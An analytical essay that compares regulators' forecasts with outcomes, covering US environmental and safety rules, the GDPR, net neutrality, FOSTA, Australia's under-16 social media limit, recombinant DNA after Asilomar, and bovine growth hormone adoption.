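An agency can also underestimate a rule's cost by being too optimistic about technology. For its 2010 renewable fuel rule, the EPA expected producers to make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They couldn't do so on a commercial scale, so fuel companies had to use more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol. Fraas and colleagues conclude from market prices that the EPA probably underestimated the rule's cost.

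They found a mistaken counterfactual in eight rules and a failure to allow for innovation in six. In the same fuel rule, for example, the EPA assumed that by 2022 a gallon of petrol would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol, so switching to ethanol would save money. The two prices stayed fairly close. For acid rain, analysts failed to foresee that power plants would cut about two million tons of sulphur dioxide for reasons unrelated to the EPA's rules, such as railway deregulation, which made cleaner coal cheaper to transport.

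Other errors came from assuming that firms could comply only by adding equipment to their existing operations. Some paper mills responded to a pollution rule by making less bleached paper, which reduced the equipment they needed. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a new standard within ten years, but they rebuilt only about 6 percent, possibly because they preferred to delay the expense. The EPA also expected most car factories to install costly equipment to capture paint fumes. Carmakers changed the paint instead, often across all their factories at once, and some had begun before the rule. The EPA had known that changing the paint would be cheaper, but hadn't expected most factories to do it.

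Market power can push costs above the forecast. Railways charged more to deliver low-sulphur coal to power plants that had no other supplier nearby, and the EPA's forecast left this out. Agencies also misjudge how much companies will save from flexible rules. One rule let paper mills meet a single limit for the whole site rather than one for each unit, and about a quarter of mills did so. Their capital costs were about 25 percent lower than forecast. In the acid rain programme, power companies traded fewer pollution permits than the EPA expected, and so missed some of the savings.

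Changing to a new method can also cause problems. Californian strawberry growers who gave up the pesticide methyl bromide faced new plant diseases, which may have slowed the switch to alternatives. Forecasts tend to describe conditions after everyone has adapted and leave out problems during the transition.

Some rules don't work as well as planned. The EPA slightly underestimated what repairs would cost under its vehicle inspection programme, but greatly overestimated how much they would reduce emissions. Agencies also often soften a rule in response to comments after they have forecast its cost, sometimes days before they issue it, and may not update the figures. Harrington and colleagues found the evidence for this "fairly strong", but anecdotal.

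The consultation process may also push cost forecasts upwards. In the 1970s, industry submitted nearly all the detailed comments on the costs in the EPA's water pollution rules, while environmental groups rarely commented and kept to general points. Firms have a strong reason to point out a forecast that is too low, but few people have a reason to look for one that is too high. This could explain why cost forecasts for regulations may be too high even though governments are known for underestimating the cost of stadiums, motorways and weapons. On those projects, the contractor and the department both want the work to go ahead, and neither gains by drawing attention to rising costs.

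Forecasters are more to blame for some of these errors than for others. The EPA could have asked carmakers about their paint, but nobody could have known which diseases strawberry growers would face.

### Do regulators overstate costs, benefits or both?

Groups that favour stricter rules say that agencies overstate costs. Public Citizen argued against "inflated" estimates in *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004). The Center for Progressive Reform (2005), a group of academics who defend health and environmental regulation, told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that agencies "routinely" overestimated costs and that OMB's draft review of the evidence was misleading. OMB replied that the group mainly cited reviews of studies OMB had already covered, and that some of the inflated forecasts came from industry rather than agencies.

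The distinction matters for acid rain, the case people cite most often. Some early industry estimates put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide at up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. The EPA's estimates were much better than industry's. It forecast a total cost of $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and later studies put the cost in 1995 and 1996 at about $700 million to $900 million. However, the EPA probably overestimated the cost per ton.

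The budget office thought agencies were more inclined to exaggerate benefits. It pointed to public choice theory, which predicts that organisations will produce information that makes their actions look good. The theory fits the benefit forecasts better than the cost forecasts, because an agency that wanted to promote its rules would also understate costs, and Harrington and colleagues found no systematic sign of that at the EPA or OSHA. Incomplete compliance is a simpler explanation and covers more of the evidence. Agencies assume that firms will follow their rules in full, and when firms don't, both the benefits and the total costs are lower than forecast.

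The two groups of researchers also chose different rules. The budget office left out nine cases from the earlier study because their original forecasts hadn't come from a US federal agency, and in seven of those nine the rule had turned out to be better value than expected. Market-based rules, such as pollution trading schemes, were over-represented in the earlier study. They made up eight of the 25 rules in its working-paper version, and regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. Harrington and colleagues say such rules probably attract so much study because permits have a market price, which makes costs easier to observe, and because economists like them.

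Fraas and colleagues also object to the budget office's choice. Only five of its 18 EPA rules were economically significant, and 13 of the verdicts came from one unpublished study. Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, called a rival estimate of the total cost of regulation "deeply problematic" and thought the office's comparison only slightly less so.

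The "outcomes" are also somewhat uncertain. In comments on the office's draft, Harrington (2005) pointed out that ex post figures are estimates too, because they depend on a counterfactual. Firms may have as much reason to exaggerate their costs after a rule takes effect as before. Some agencies also intend a cost forecast as an upper limit, and a grader who treats it as a best guess will wrongly call it an overestimate.

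NHTSA had the best record of any agency in the 47-rule study. It was the only one that underestimated benefits, and its cost forecasts were too high three times, too low twice and accurate three times. It had also produced about half of the follow-up studies listed in the office's draft. Its good record could mean that an agency learns from checking its forecasts, or that it judges its own forecasts leniently.

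There is fairly good evidence that agencies overstate benefits, although much of it comes from OSHA. Agencies probably overstate total costs as well, partly because their rules achieve less than planned. The claim that they overstate unit costs is convincing for market-based rules but weak for other rules.

### The ergonomics rule

The budget office's 2005 report also shows how a correct observation about a forecast can lead to a bad inference about a policy. In November 2000 OSHA issued a rule to reduce injuries from heavy lifting, repetitive movements and similar strains. OSHA predicted in its impact assessment that such injuries would fall from 647,344 a year to 517,344 after ten years of compliance. Congress repealed the rule in March 2001, before it took effect. In 2003 there were 435,180 such injuries.

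The fall without the rule was 212,164, about 63 percent more than OSHA had predicted with the rule. The Office of Management and Budget considered this "strongly suggestive" evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive. The office suggested that employers had acted voluntarily because injuries cost them money in compensation and lost work.

The figures do count against OSHA's forecast, because if injuries would have fallen anyway, the rule had fewer left to prevent. OSHA had predicted that the rule would reduce injuries by about 20 percent, or 130,000 a year. The same percentage of the 2003 figure is about 87,000, so the benefits would have been a third smaller.

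But the office compared actual injuries without the rule to OSHA's forecast of injuries with it. To show that the rule would have done harm, the office needed an estimate of how many injuries would actually have occurred in 2003 under the rule. If the rule had still prevented a fifth of injuries, there would have been about 348,000 rather than 435,180. The rule might have disrupted better voluntary efforts, but the injury totals are not evidence of that.

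"Counterproductive" could also mean that the rule's costs would have exceeded its benefits. The office put the cost at $4.8 billion a year, but it had left the benefits out of its accounts because it considered the estimates too speculative. Without a figure for benefits, it couldn't show that the costs were larger.

The comparison also has data problems. The office gives no year for the starting figure of 647,344, so it is unclear how long the fall took or whether injuries were already falling before the repeal. Employers may also have recorded fewer injuries without making anyone safer. The evidence supports the conclusion that OSHA overestimated how many injuries there would be without the rule, but not that workers were better off because Congress repealed it.

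### Which technologies the studies cover

Most of the technologies in these studies are industrial. The 47 rules deal with things like textile mills, air bags, refrigerators, pesticides and nuclear power stations. The 13 rules in the later EPA review deal with fuels, engines, paper mills and drinking water. Researchers know most about power plants, because American agencies publish detailed figures on their emissions and operating costs. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about the acid rain programme alone.

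None of the 47 rules is about digital technology. The latest dates from 1996, and none came from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, so the sample can't show how accurate forecasts about data protection or net neutrality have been. Some of the causes of error probably carry over, since software firms can also change their products to avoid a rule, but the errors may differ in size and direction. A filter or an air bag has a market price that an analyst can look up afterwards, whereas much of the disagreement over digital rules is about products that companies never launch and firms that never start.

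## What became of the forecasts about internet and social media rules?

Nobody seems to have compared forecasts with outcomes for a large set of digital rules, as the US budget office did for 47 mostly industrial rules. The evidence comes from individual cases, and researchers have usually studied what a law did without comparing that with what its authors predicted. Four cases are documented well enough to check: the EU's data protection law, the American fight over net neutrality, a US law on websites and sex trafficking, and Australia's minimum age for social media.

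### The EU's data protection law

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations in the EU handle personal data. Before that, each member state had its own law based on a 1995 directive. A retailer with shops in 15 countries might have had to register its customer records with ten national regulators and pay local lawyers for advice on how to do so.

In its *Impact Assessment* (2012), the European Commission forecast that a single law would cut the administrative burden on business by about €2.3 billion a year. Most of the saving would come from ending the need to adapt to different national laws. The Commission's staff had no count of the firms that did this, so they built one:

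1. They started with the EU's 21 million businesses.
2. They assumed that the old rules were a real burden on 42 percent of them, or 8.8 million. That figure is midway between two compliance rates, 36 and 48 percent, from a panel of about 380 small firms.
3. They took 21 percent of those, or 1.85 million, because 21 percent of retailers in a survey sold to consumers in other EU countries.
4. They halved the result to 926,000, on the assumption that half of these firms had a branch or agent abroad.

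Each firm would spend €5,000 every five years, or €1,000 a year, on lawyers, translation and clerical work for each additional country. Some firms were active in "two or three" other countries and some in "at least four". Counting these as two and four gives €2.911 billion a year, exactly the Commission's total. The staff then subtracted the cost of the new paperwork that the law would create.

| Item | Effect on burden (€ billion a year) |
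|---|---|
| No more adapting to different national laws | −2.91 |
| No more routine notifications to regulators | −0.13 |
| Clearer privacy notices (0.88 once, spread over five years) | +0.18 |
| Demonstrating compliance | +0.58 |
| Reporting more data breaches | +0.02 |
| Net | −2.26 |

The annex that contains these calculations gives a smaller net saving, €1.56 billion. The difference appears to come from how the €0.88 billion cost of the privacy notices is counted. The net saving is €1.56 billion if the whole cost falls in one year and €2.3 billion if it is spread over five.

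The forecast was very sensitive to its weakest assumptions. If a quarter of the cross-border firms, rather than half, had a branch abroad, the net saving would have been about €0.8 billion. The 21 percent figure is also doubtful, because the survey behind it covered firms with more than ten employees, and about 92 percent of EU businesses have fewer than ten.

The forecast saving of €2.3 billion also counted only paperwork costs, so it left out the cost of hiring data protection officers. The Commission calculated separately that if all 40,000 large companies had to hire one, they would spend €3.2 billion a year, more than the entire saving. It thought this figure was much too high and assumed that 90 percent of the companies already had someone doing the job, which reduced the cost to €320 million.

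Some officials had doubts at the time. The Commission's own Impact Assessment Board reviewed a draft of the *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011) and asked for cost and benefit estimates with a "clear and robust" basis. The staff then redid the calculations. The British government published a rival assessment. The law firm Hunton reported in *UK concerned about economic impact of European data protection reform proposals* that the Ministry of Justice thought the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

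To test its forecast, the Commission proposed regular surveys to collect a list of indicators, starting with the time and money firms spent complying with the law in other member states. No published study appears to have used such figures to check the €2.3 billion forecast. The law had also changed by the time it passed in 2016. The forecast assumed that the costs of differing national laws would disappear completely, but the final text let governments keep their own rules in several areas. For example, each country can choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to online services using their data.

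Economists have measured other effects instead. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer and colleagues, compared European and American firms' use of cloud computing. It estimated that the GDPR made data about 20 percent more expensive for European firms, which stored 26 percent less of it than comparable American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen and colleagues, came closer to measuring products that companies never launch. It found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half.

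The French data protection regulator, CNIL, reviewed this research in *GDPR* (2025), a paper for a conference it held with the French Treasury. According to CNIL, a 2024 study by Frey and Presidente found that technology firms in the EU lost 2.1 percent of their profits but no sales. CNIL also cites two papers that found cybersecurity benefits, and one that found operational benefits for American financial companies that complied.

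CNIL thinks no overall verdict is possible yet, for several reasons. Most studies compare firms that must follow the GDPR with firms that don't have to, but American companies with European customers must follow it too, and some have changed their practices everywhere. If the comparison group also pays for compliance, the study will understate the cost. It can also be hard to separate the law's effects from those of large companies' responses to it. CNIL objects to the app study because it thinks Google's actions in its app store explain the result. Much of the research covers online advertising, which the GDPR hurts most, and its results don't apply to manufacturers or banks.

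The GDPR's benefits are even harder to measure. In *The economic impact of GDPR, 5 years on* (2024), CNIL concluded that researchers had concentrated on costs and said too little about gains to individuals. Privacy has no market price, and many people who avoid fraud or unwanted sales calls will never know that the law helped them. According to CNIL's summary, speakers at the 2025 conference warned of a "lamp post effect", in which researchers study whatever somebody has already measured.

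CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in presenting the law favourably. It expects the effect on individuals to be positive but admits that very few studies have tried to measure it. It also argues that firms can't be paying high compliance costs in a country where the law is poorly enforced, but careful firms could be paying them while others ignore the law.

The €2.3 billion forecast is therefore unscored, and it covered only paperwork. The evidence on data costs and profits makes it hard to believe that the GDPR saved the average technology firm money. It doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile, which depends mainly on privacy.

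### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules in 2010. It strengthened them in 2015 by placing broadband under Title II, the part of communications law written for telephone companies. In December 2017, under a new chairman, it repealed them.

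The FCC's majority expected providers to invest more in their networks after the repeal of the 2015 net neutrality rules, because it believed the rules had reduced investment. Defenders of the rules predicted the end of the open internet. They feared that providers would block or slow down competitors and sell "fast lanes" to companies that could afford them. Investment can be measured, but nobody had set a date for "the end of the open internet" or agreed on how to test for it.

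In 2019 the economist Christopher Hooton published the best-known test of the investment forecast, *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate*. He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that wasn't. Suppose regulated firms raise their investment from $100 million to $104 million after a rule, while similar unregulated firms go from $100 million to $110 million. A before-and-after comparison suggests the rule added $4 million. Difference-in-differences suggests it reduced investment by $6 million. This assumes both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which nobody can observe.

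Hooton tracked new capital spending from 2009 to 2018 by all the telecommunications firms registered with the US financial regulator. He found no increase or decrease in spending from the rule changes in 2010, 2015 and 2017. The study is better evidence about the 2015 rules than about the repeal, which took effect in June 2018, a few months before the data end.

Hooton was a scholar at George Washington University, but he was also chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group for internet companies that supported the rules. His earlier report for the association, *An empirical investigation of the impacts of net neutrality*, found "strong evidence" for keeping the rules. The Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, pointed out his job at the association when it attacked the 2019 study. But the center also had a stake, since by its own account the FCC had relied largely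 on its research when concluding that Title II reduced investment.

That research was mainly the work of George Ford, the Phoenix Center's chief economist. According to the Benton Institute's summary of *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, he estimated that telecommunications investment between 2011 and 2015 was 20 to 30 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of $30 billion to $40 billion a year. He and Hooton disagree partly about when the policy began. Ford counts from when Title II entered the debate, on the theory that the threat alone would deter investors, so most of the loss he found came before the FCC applied Title II. A threat can deter investment, but 20 to 30 percent is a lot to attribute to one, and anything else that reduced telecommunications investment in those years would look the same in his data.

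The FCC had originally argued that net neutrality would increase investment, through a "virtuous circle" in which better online services create demand for better networks. Ford made a better point at the Phoenix Center in 2017, that a finding of no effect also counts against this forecast. If Hooton is right, the FCC was wrong both when it predicted that the rules would increase investment and when it later claimed that they reduced it.

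A comparison of OECD countries by a group of European economists supports the critics. The economists found that countries with net neutrality rules had less investment in fibre networks and fewer fibre subscriptions, and they advised governments against strict rules. Studying many countries gives researchers more policy changes to compare than studying one, but countries that adopt strict rules may also regulate telecommunications differently in other ways, and it is hard to account for all of them. This result and Hooton's could both be right, because Hooton measured total capital spending by telecommunications firms, and fibre is only part of that.

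The federal repeal was a poor test of what would happen without any rules, because some states passed their own. Washington State passed a net neutrality law before the repeal took effect. California passed a stricter one in September 2018, although legal challenges delayed its enforcement until 2021. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ruled that the FCC couldn't impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws. When California began enforcing its law, AT&T stopped letting companies pay to exempt their content from customers' data limits. It ended the program nationwide because it couldn't easily run it in only some states.

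Predictions that the internet would rapidly collapse were wrong, but defenders of the rules can argue that state laws, and the threat of new federal ones, restrained providers. There is also no good evidence for the FCC's forecast of higher investment. The best-supported claim is that strict rules somewhat reduce investment in fibre, but the evidence for it comes from other countries.

### The 2018 law on websites and sex trafficking

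Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American websites are generally not liable for what their users post. In April 2018 Congress made an exception with FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act. FOSTA let victims sue and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties if the operator recklessly disregards sex trafficking.

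Supporters of the bill predicted that prosecutors and victims would finally be able to act against websites such as Backpage, which carried advertisements for sex, and that this would reduce trafficking. The Senate passed the bill by 97 votes to 2. Opponents, including digital rights groups and sex workers, predicted that cautious websites would remove lawful content, that sex workers would lose the means to screen clients, and that the trade would move to places where police would find it harder to follow. The Department of Justice supported the bill's aim but warned Congress that part of it could make prosecutions harder by giving prosecutors more to prove.

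In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that federal prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new offence by March 2021. The prosecutors told the auditors that the law was still new and that they had succeeded with older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering. One person had sued for damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the case. No court had ordered restitution to victims under the law.

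The prediction that prosecutors needed the new offence did badly, because they seized Backpage under existing laws five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. FOSTA may still have deterred other websites without a prosecution. Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, citing the law. That also supports the opponents' prediction that websites would remove lawful content, since most personal advertisements had nothing to do with trafficking.

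The auditors found that the market had broken up after April 2018. Some websites moved abroad, and advertisers spread across more platforms, including social media. This made it harder to gather tips and evidence, much as opponents had predicted. But the seizure of Backpage and the new law came in the same week, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects, and officials mostly blamed the seizure for the lost evidence.

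Nobody knows whether trafficking fell. Congress ordered the 2021 study in FOSTA but asked only about damages and restitution. Trafficking is hidden, and counts of advertisements or arrests also change when criminals switch websites or police change their priorities. The prediction that sex workers would be in more danger is also unresolved, because the surveys that support it are small and rely on volunteers.

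### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms can be fined up to about A$50 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, has focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

The government predicted that the law would protect children's mental health and safety. Platforms predicted that it would be hard to enforce and would push children towards less regulated services. YouTube added that children would keep watching without accounts, and so lose the parental controls attached to them. More than 140 researchers and child welfare experts signed an open letter in 2024 calling an age limit too blunt an instrument.

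*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 in the weeks before the law took effect. Of those who used social media, only 25 percent intended to stop completely, 34 percent planned to continue without an account, 35 percent planned to get around the restrictions and keep one, and the remaining 6 percent were about to turn 16. The paper also reports that children who had started younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and it treats this as support for the law. But starting age accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in symptoms, and anxious children may start using social media earlier.

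Australia was much better prepared to check the results of its law than the EU or the United States had been. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) describes a survey of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, completed around the time the law took effect. Researchers planned to question them again after three, six, 12 and 24 months, and to add interviews, smartphone tracking and official records. Stanford University's Social Media Lab is the main academic partner. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the team also registered details of the study on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers record their plans. Registration makes it harder to drop an outcome later if the result is embarrassing.

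The team set out in advance how the law was supposed to work. First, platforms would remove accounts. Children would then spend less time on the restricted platforms, encounter fewer harms and do more things that were good for them. Better mental health would come later. A grader can check this order of events, but the team gave only directions for the short-term outcomes, such as "less time", and no amounts, so a very small improvement would count as a success.

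In January 2026, eSafety announced that platforms had removed 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*). A research protocol, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, had estimated that about 1.2 million young people would lose accounts. That would mean roughly four accounts each, so many were probably duplicates or out of use, and the total can't show how many children left the platforms.

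The survey at three months covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, and eSafety compared their answers with those the same children had given earlier.

| Share of children | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

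Children's account ownership fell by about a fifth, but their use hardly fell. Many had never needed an account, especially to watch YouTube. Children also overestimated how much they would comply. A quarter of the users in Bilston and colleagues' survey had planned to stop, but the number of users in eSafety's survey fell by only about one in 20. The gap is large, although the samples differ, and Bilston and colleagues' was relatively well-off and urban.

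An independent study found much the same. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, to whom the law doesn't apply. If use would otherwise have risen in every age group, the law may have had a small effect by preventing some of the rise.

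The government's survey has no such comparison group. Children tend to use more social media as they get older, so a before-and-after comparison over four months may slightly understate what the law did. But children who know they aren't supposed to have an account may be less willing to admit having one, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

The critics were right that most children would stay, but partly for the wrong reason, because children didn't need much cunning to do it. When asked why they still had an account, half said that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said that it had got their age wrong. Listing a false age was common, at 37 percent, but few used technical tricks. Platforms carry out the age checks, so when they predict that a law will be hard to enforce, they are also predicting their own behaviour. Mediaweek reported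 in *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026) that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were under investigation by the end of March.

The evidence that children moved elsewhere is weak. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, and the number using BeReal rose from about two children in the sample to about 18. Children also used messaging apps and online games more often. But messaging increased only among girls, who were using social media as often as before, so they weren't replacing one with the other. Another side effect, which may matter more, is that the share of surveyed parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent.

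Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 percent thought the law had had no effect on them. This doesn't refute the government's forecast, because officials hadn't expected mental health to improve within three months, and a law that removed few children from social media was unlikely to improve it. eSafety concludes that the conditions for the law to work "have yet to be met". It both enforces the law and runs the evaluation, but the findings are unflattering enough that this dual role is little reason to distrust them. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* describes a separate four-wave study of mental health that Bilston and colleagues are running. eSafety's 12-month survey was due in November and December 2026.

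### Which claims could be settled?

None of the main forecasts in these four cases came with a probability, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. The claims researchers could settle were about events somebody had reason to count, such as prosecutors using a new offence or children losing their accounts. Most of these claims took between a few months and three years to settle. The claims that mattered most to voters, about privacy, trafficking, an open internet and children's mental health, are still in dispute.

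These forecasts are hard to settle partly because data are missing, but also because each side can say its forecast was never fairly tested. Supporters of the GDPR and of the Australian age limit can blame weak enforcement. Defenders of net neutrality can say that state laws prevented the harm they predicted. These explanations may well be true, but they are hard to judge because nobody stated beforehand how much enforcement the forecasts assumed.

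A forecaster can rule out this excuse by making the forecast conditional on a level of compliance. For instance, an Australian official could have predicted that if the share of under-16s with accounts fell below 10 percent, average scores on a named anxiety questionnaire would improve by a stated amount within two years, compared with a stated baseline forecast. A second forecast could predict that the share would fall that far. If it didn't, the official would be wrong about enforcement, and the anxiety forecast would be set aside. eSafety's last planned survey is in late 2027, so the government, the platforms and their critics still have time to publish such forecasts.

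## What became of the forecasts about biotechnology?

Many early forecasts about biotechnology can now be checked, and a few gave figures and dates. In the 1980s American officials and economists greatly overestimated how much milk a cow would give in 2000 and how many farmers would inject their herds with a genetically engineered hormone. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to the company's main herbicide, but dozens of species have since done so. The warnings about the first gene-splicing experiments are harder to judge, because the disasters people feared haven't happened.

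### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. Some worried that the added genes might turn laboratory bacteria into new pathogens, according to Michigan Public (2025). Researchers voluntarily stopped work, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California, as Greenfieldboyce (2025) recounts in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits on genetic engineering*. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976.

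Congress held hearings and considered several bills to regulate the research, but passed none. Critics warned of epidemics and of gut bacteria that could spread cancer genes. Supporters promised cheap human insulin and cereals that would make their own nitrogen fertiliser. Neither side usually gave a date or a probability. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, but nobody was selling a nitrogen-fixing cereal by 2000.

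The Institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. By then they had some direct evidence. In one set of experiments, scientists gave mice a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice rarely if ever became infected. Like the early tests of embedded chips before the year 2000, these experiments checked one part of the warning without waiting for a disaster, though they covered only one virus and one strain of bacteria.

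No known epidemic has come from a recombinant DNA experiment. That is strong evidence against anyone who was sure one would happen, but weak evidence against anyone who thought one unlikely and still wanted to be careful. Suppose that in 1975 one expert gave a 10 percent chance of a serious outbreak within 50 years, and another gave 0.1 percent. The first expert therefore gave a 90 percent chance of 50 years without an outbreak, and the second gave 99.9 percent. For a listener who had found them equally credible, the chance that the first expert was right falls only from 50 percent to 47 percent. If that expert had instead given a 90 percent chance of an outbreak, it would fall to 9 percent.

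Precautions make the warnings even harder to grade. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended Asilomar, later bred a strain of bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. If a critic had predicted that careless work with ordinary strains would cause an outbreak, that prediction was never fully tested. The years after 1978 are a better test, because scientists did far more experiments under looser rules. Those experiments caused no known outbreak. However, the strictest rules stayed in place for the most dangerous work, and minor infections among laboratory staff could have gone unnoticed, much as Finley's reporting stations could miss a tornado.

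In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Their subjects included biological weapons, synthetic cells and combining AI with biotechnology, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. People disagreed about what the first meeting had been like. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended it, told Michigan Public that fears about safety had prompted the meeting, but that most attendees were more excited than worried about the research.

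Critics concentrated on who gets to make the rules. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that letting scientists govern themselves protected their freedom in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. One attendee of the 2025 Asilomar conference complained on the campaign site GMWatch that most participants worked in biotechnology. The organisers drafted statements for people to sign, but the meeting produced no joint statement, as Bossu (2025) points out in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. These are reasonable complaints about legitimacy, but they don't help settle whether the fears of 1975 were justified.

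### Bovine growth hormone

Cows produce a growth hormone, bovine somatotropin, that affects how much milk they give. Around 1980 scientists transferred the gene for it into bacteria, which could then make the hormone cheaply, and several companies planned to sell it to dairy farmers as an injection.

The Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory body on technology, included the hormone in a forecast of American farming in 2000. For its *Technology, Public Policy, and the Changing Structure of American Agriculture* (1986), it used workshops and a Delphi survey to collect experts' estimates of when each group of technologies would go on sale, how much it would raise output, and how quickly farmers would adopt it. Analysts fitted an S-shaped curve to the adoption estimates and combined it with the expected gains in output.

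The experts thought the hormone would raise a cow's yield by 25.6 percent and that farmers would start using it between 1987 and 1989. But regulators didn't approve it until November 1993. According to Department of Agriculture statistics, the average cow gave about 18,200 pounds of milk in 2000.

| Forecast for 2000 | Milk per cow (pounds) | Error (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely case | 24,700 | +6,500 |
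| More new technology | 26,100 | +7,900 |
| No new technology | 15,700 | −2,500 |
| Trend of 1960–82 continues | 19,500 | +1,300 |

The last row is a baseline forecast, calculated from the 2.6 percent annual growth the office reported for 1960 to 1982 (12,316 × 1.026¹⁸). It is more accurate than all three of the office's scenarios. The hormone explains only part of the error. Even if it had raised every cow's yield by 25.6 percent, the average in 2000 would have been about 22,000 pounds, so the experts must have expected too much from other technologies too.

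The forecasts were more accurate for crop yields. For 2000, they were 139 bushels of corn an acre and 37 of soybeans, and the national averages were about 137 and 38. But the forecasts were also that biotechnology would transform animal farming first and crops mostly after 2000, and the reverse happened.

Economists also overestimated how many farmers would use the hormone. *The Adoption and Disadoption of Recombinant Bovine Somatotropin* (An, 2008) lists three forecasts from the 1980s, of 63 to 85 percent, 70 percent and 98 percent. National surveys found that 17 percent of dairies used it in 2000 and 17 percent of conventional dairies in 2005. More than 29 percent of farmers who had ever used it had stopped.

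Forecasters were still too optimistic when the hormone was about to go on sale. According to an official 1994 forecast, more than 50 percent of farms would use it within three to five years. After five years, 15.4 percent of Wisconsin farms were using it, according to a survey reported in *Use and Implications of Bovine Somatotropin for the Wisconsin Dairy Sector* (Barham, Jackson-Smith and Moon, 2001).

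The share of farms using the hormone slightly understates its importance, because large farms were much more likely to use it. In Wisconsin, 75 percent of herds with over 200 cows received it, compared with 5 percent of herds with fewer than 50. Barham and Foltz, in *rBST Adoption in the United States*, estimate that farmers were treating about 17 percent of the nation's cows by 2001. Even if each treated cow gave 20 percent more milk, the national supply would have risen by only about 3.5 percent.

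### Why so few farmers used the hormone

The main reason was money. The hormone increased milk production, but studies of working farms found no clear increase in profit. In one Wisconsin survey that An cites, 82 percent of farmers who had stopped using it said it wasn't cost-effective. Treated cows need more feed and lose condition quickly without it, so the hormone worked best on farms that already managed feeding closely. Farmers could also stop at little cost, since they hadn't had to buy equipment. Forecasters had mostly assumed that users would treat nearly the whole herd, but farmers typically treated about half their cows.

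Consumers mattered too. Barham and colleagues point out that forecasters hadn't foreseen a separate market for milk from untreated cows. One Oregon farmer told Capital Press (*Dairymen reject rBST largely on economic grounds*, 2013) that he stopped using the hormone because he would have had to pay to ship his milk separately.

At least two economists, Larson and Kuchler, warned in 1990 that the hormone might be much less profitable than people expected. Barham and Foltz think both sides had reasons to ignore such warnings. Opponents needed a powerful technology to make their predictions of ruin convincing, and Monsanto wanted early sales. People argued about whether a revolution in dairy farming would be good or bad, but few asked whether it would happen.

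One group did check its own forecast. Before the hormone went on sale, the economist L. J. Butler and two colleagues used surveys of Californian dairy farmers to predict that 63 percent would adopt it. In *Adoption and Diffusion of Biotechnology*, Butler and Henriques compared this forecast with a survey from 1997 and 1998 and called their ability to project adoption "fairly accurate". In that survey, 27.7 percent of farmers were using the hormone and 17.8 percent had used it and stopped. Even counting both groups as adopters gives 45.5 percent, well below the 63 percent predicted.

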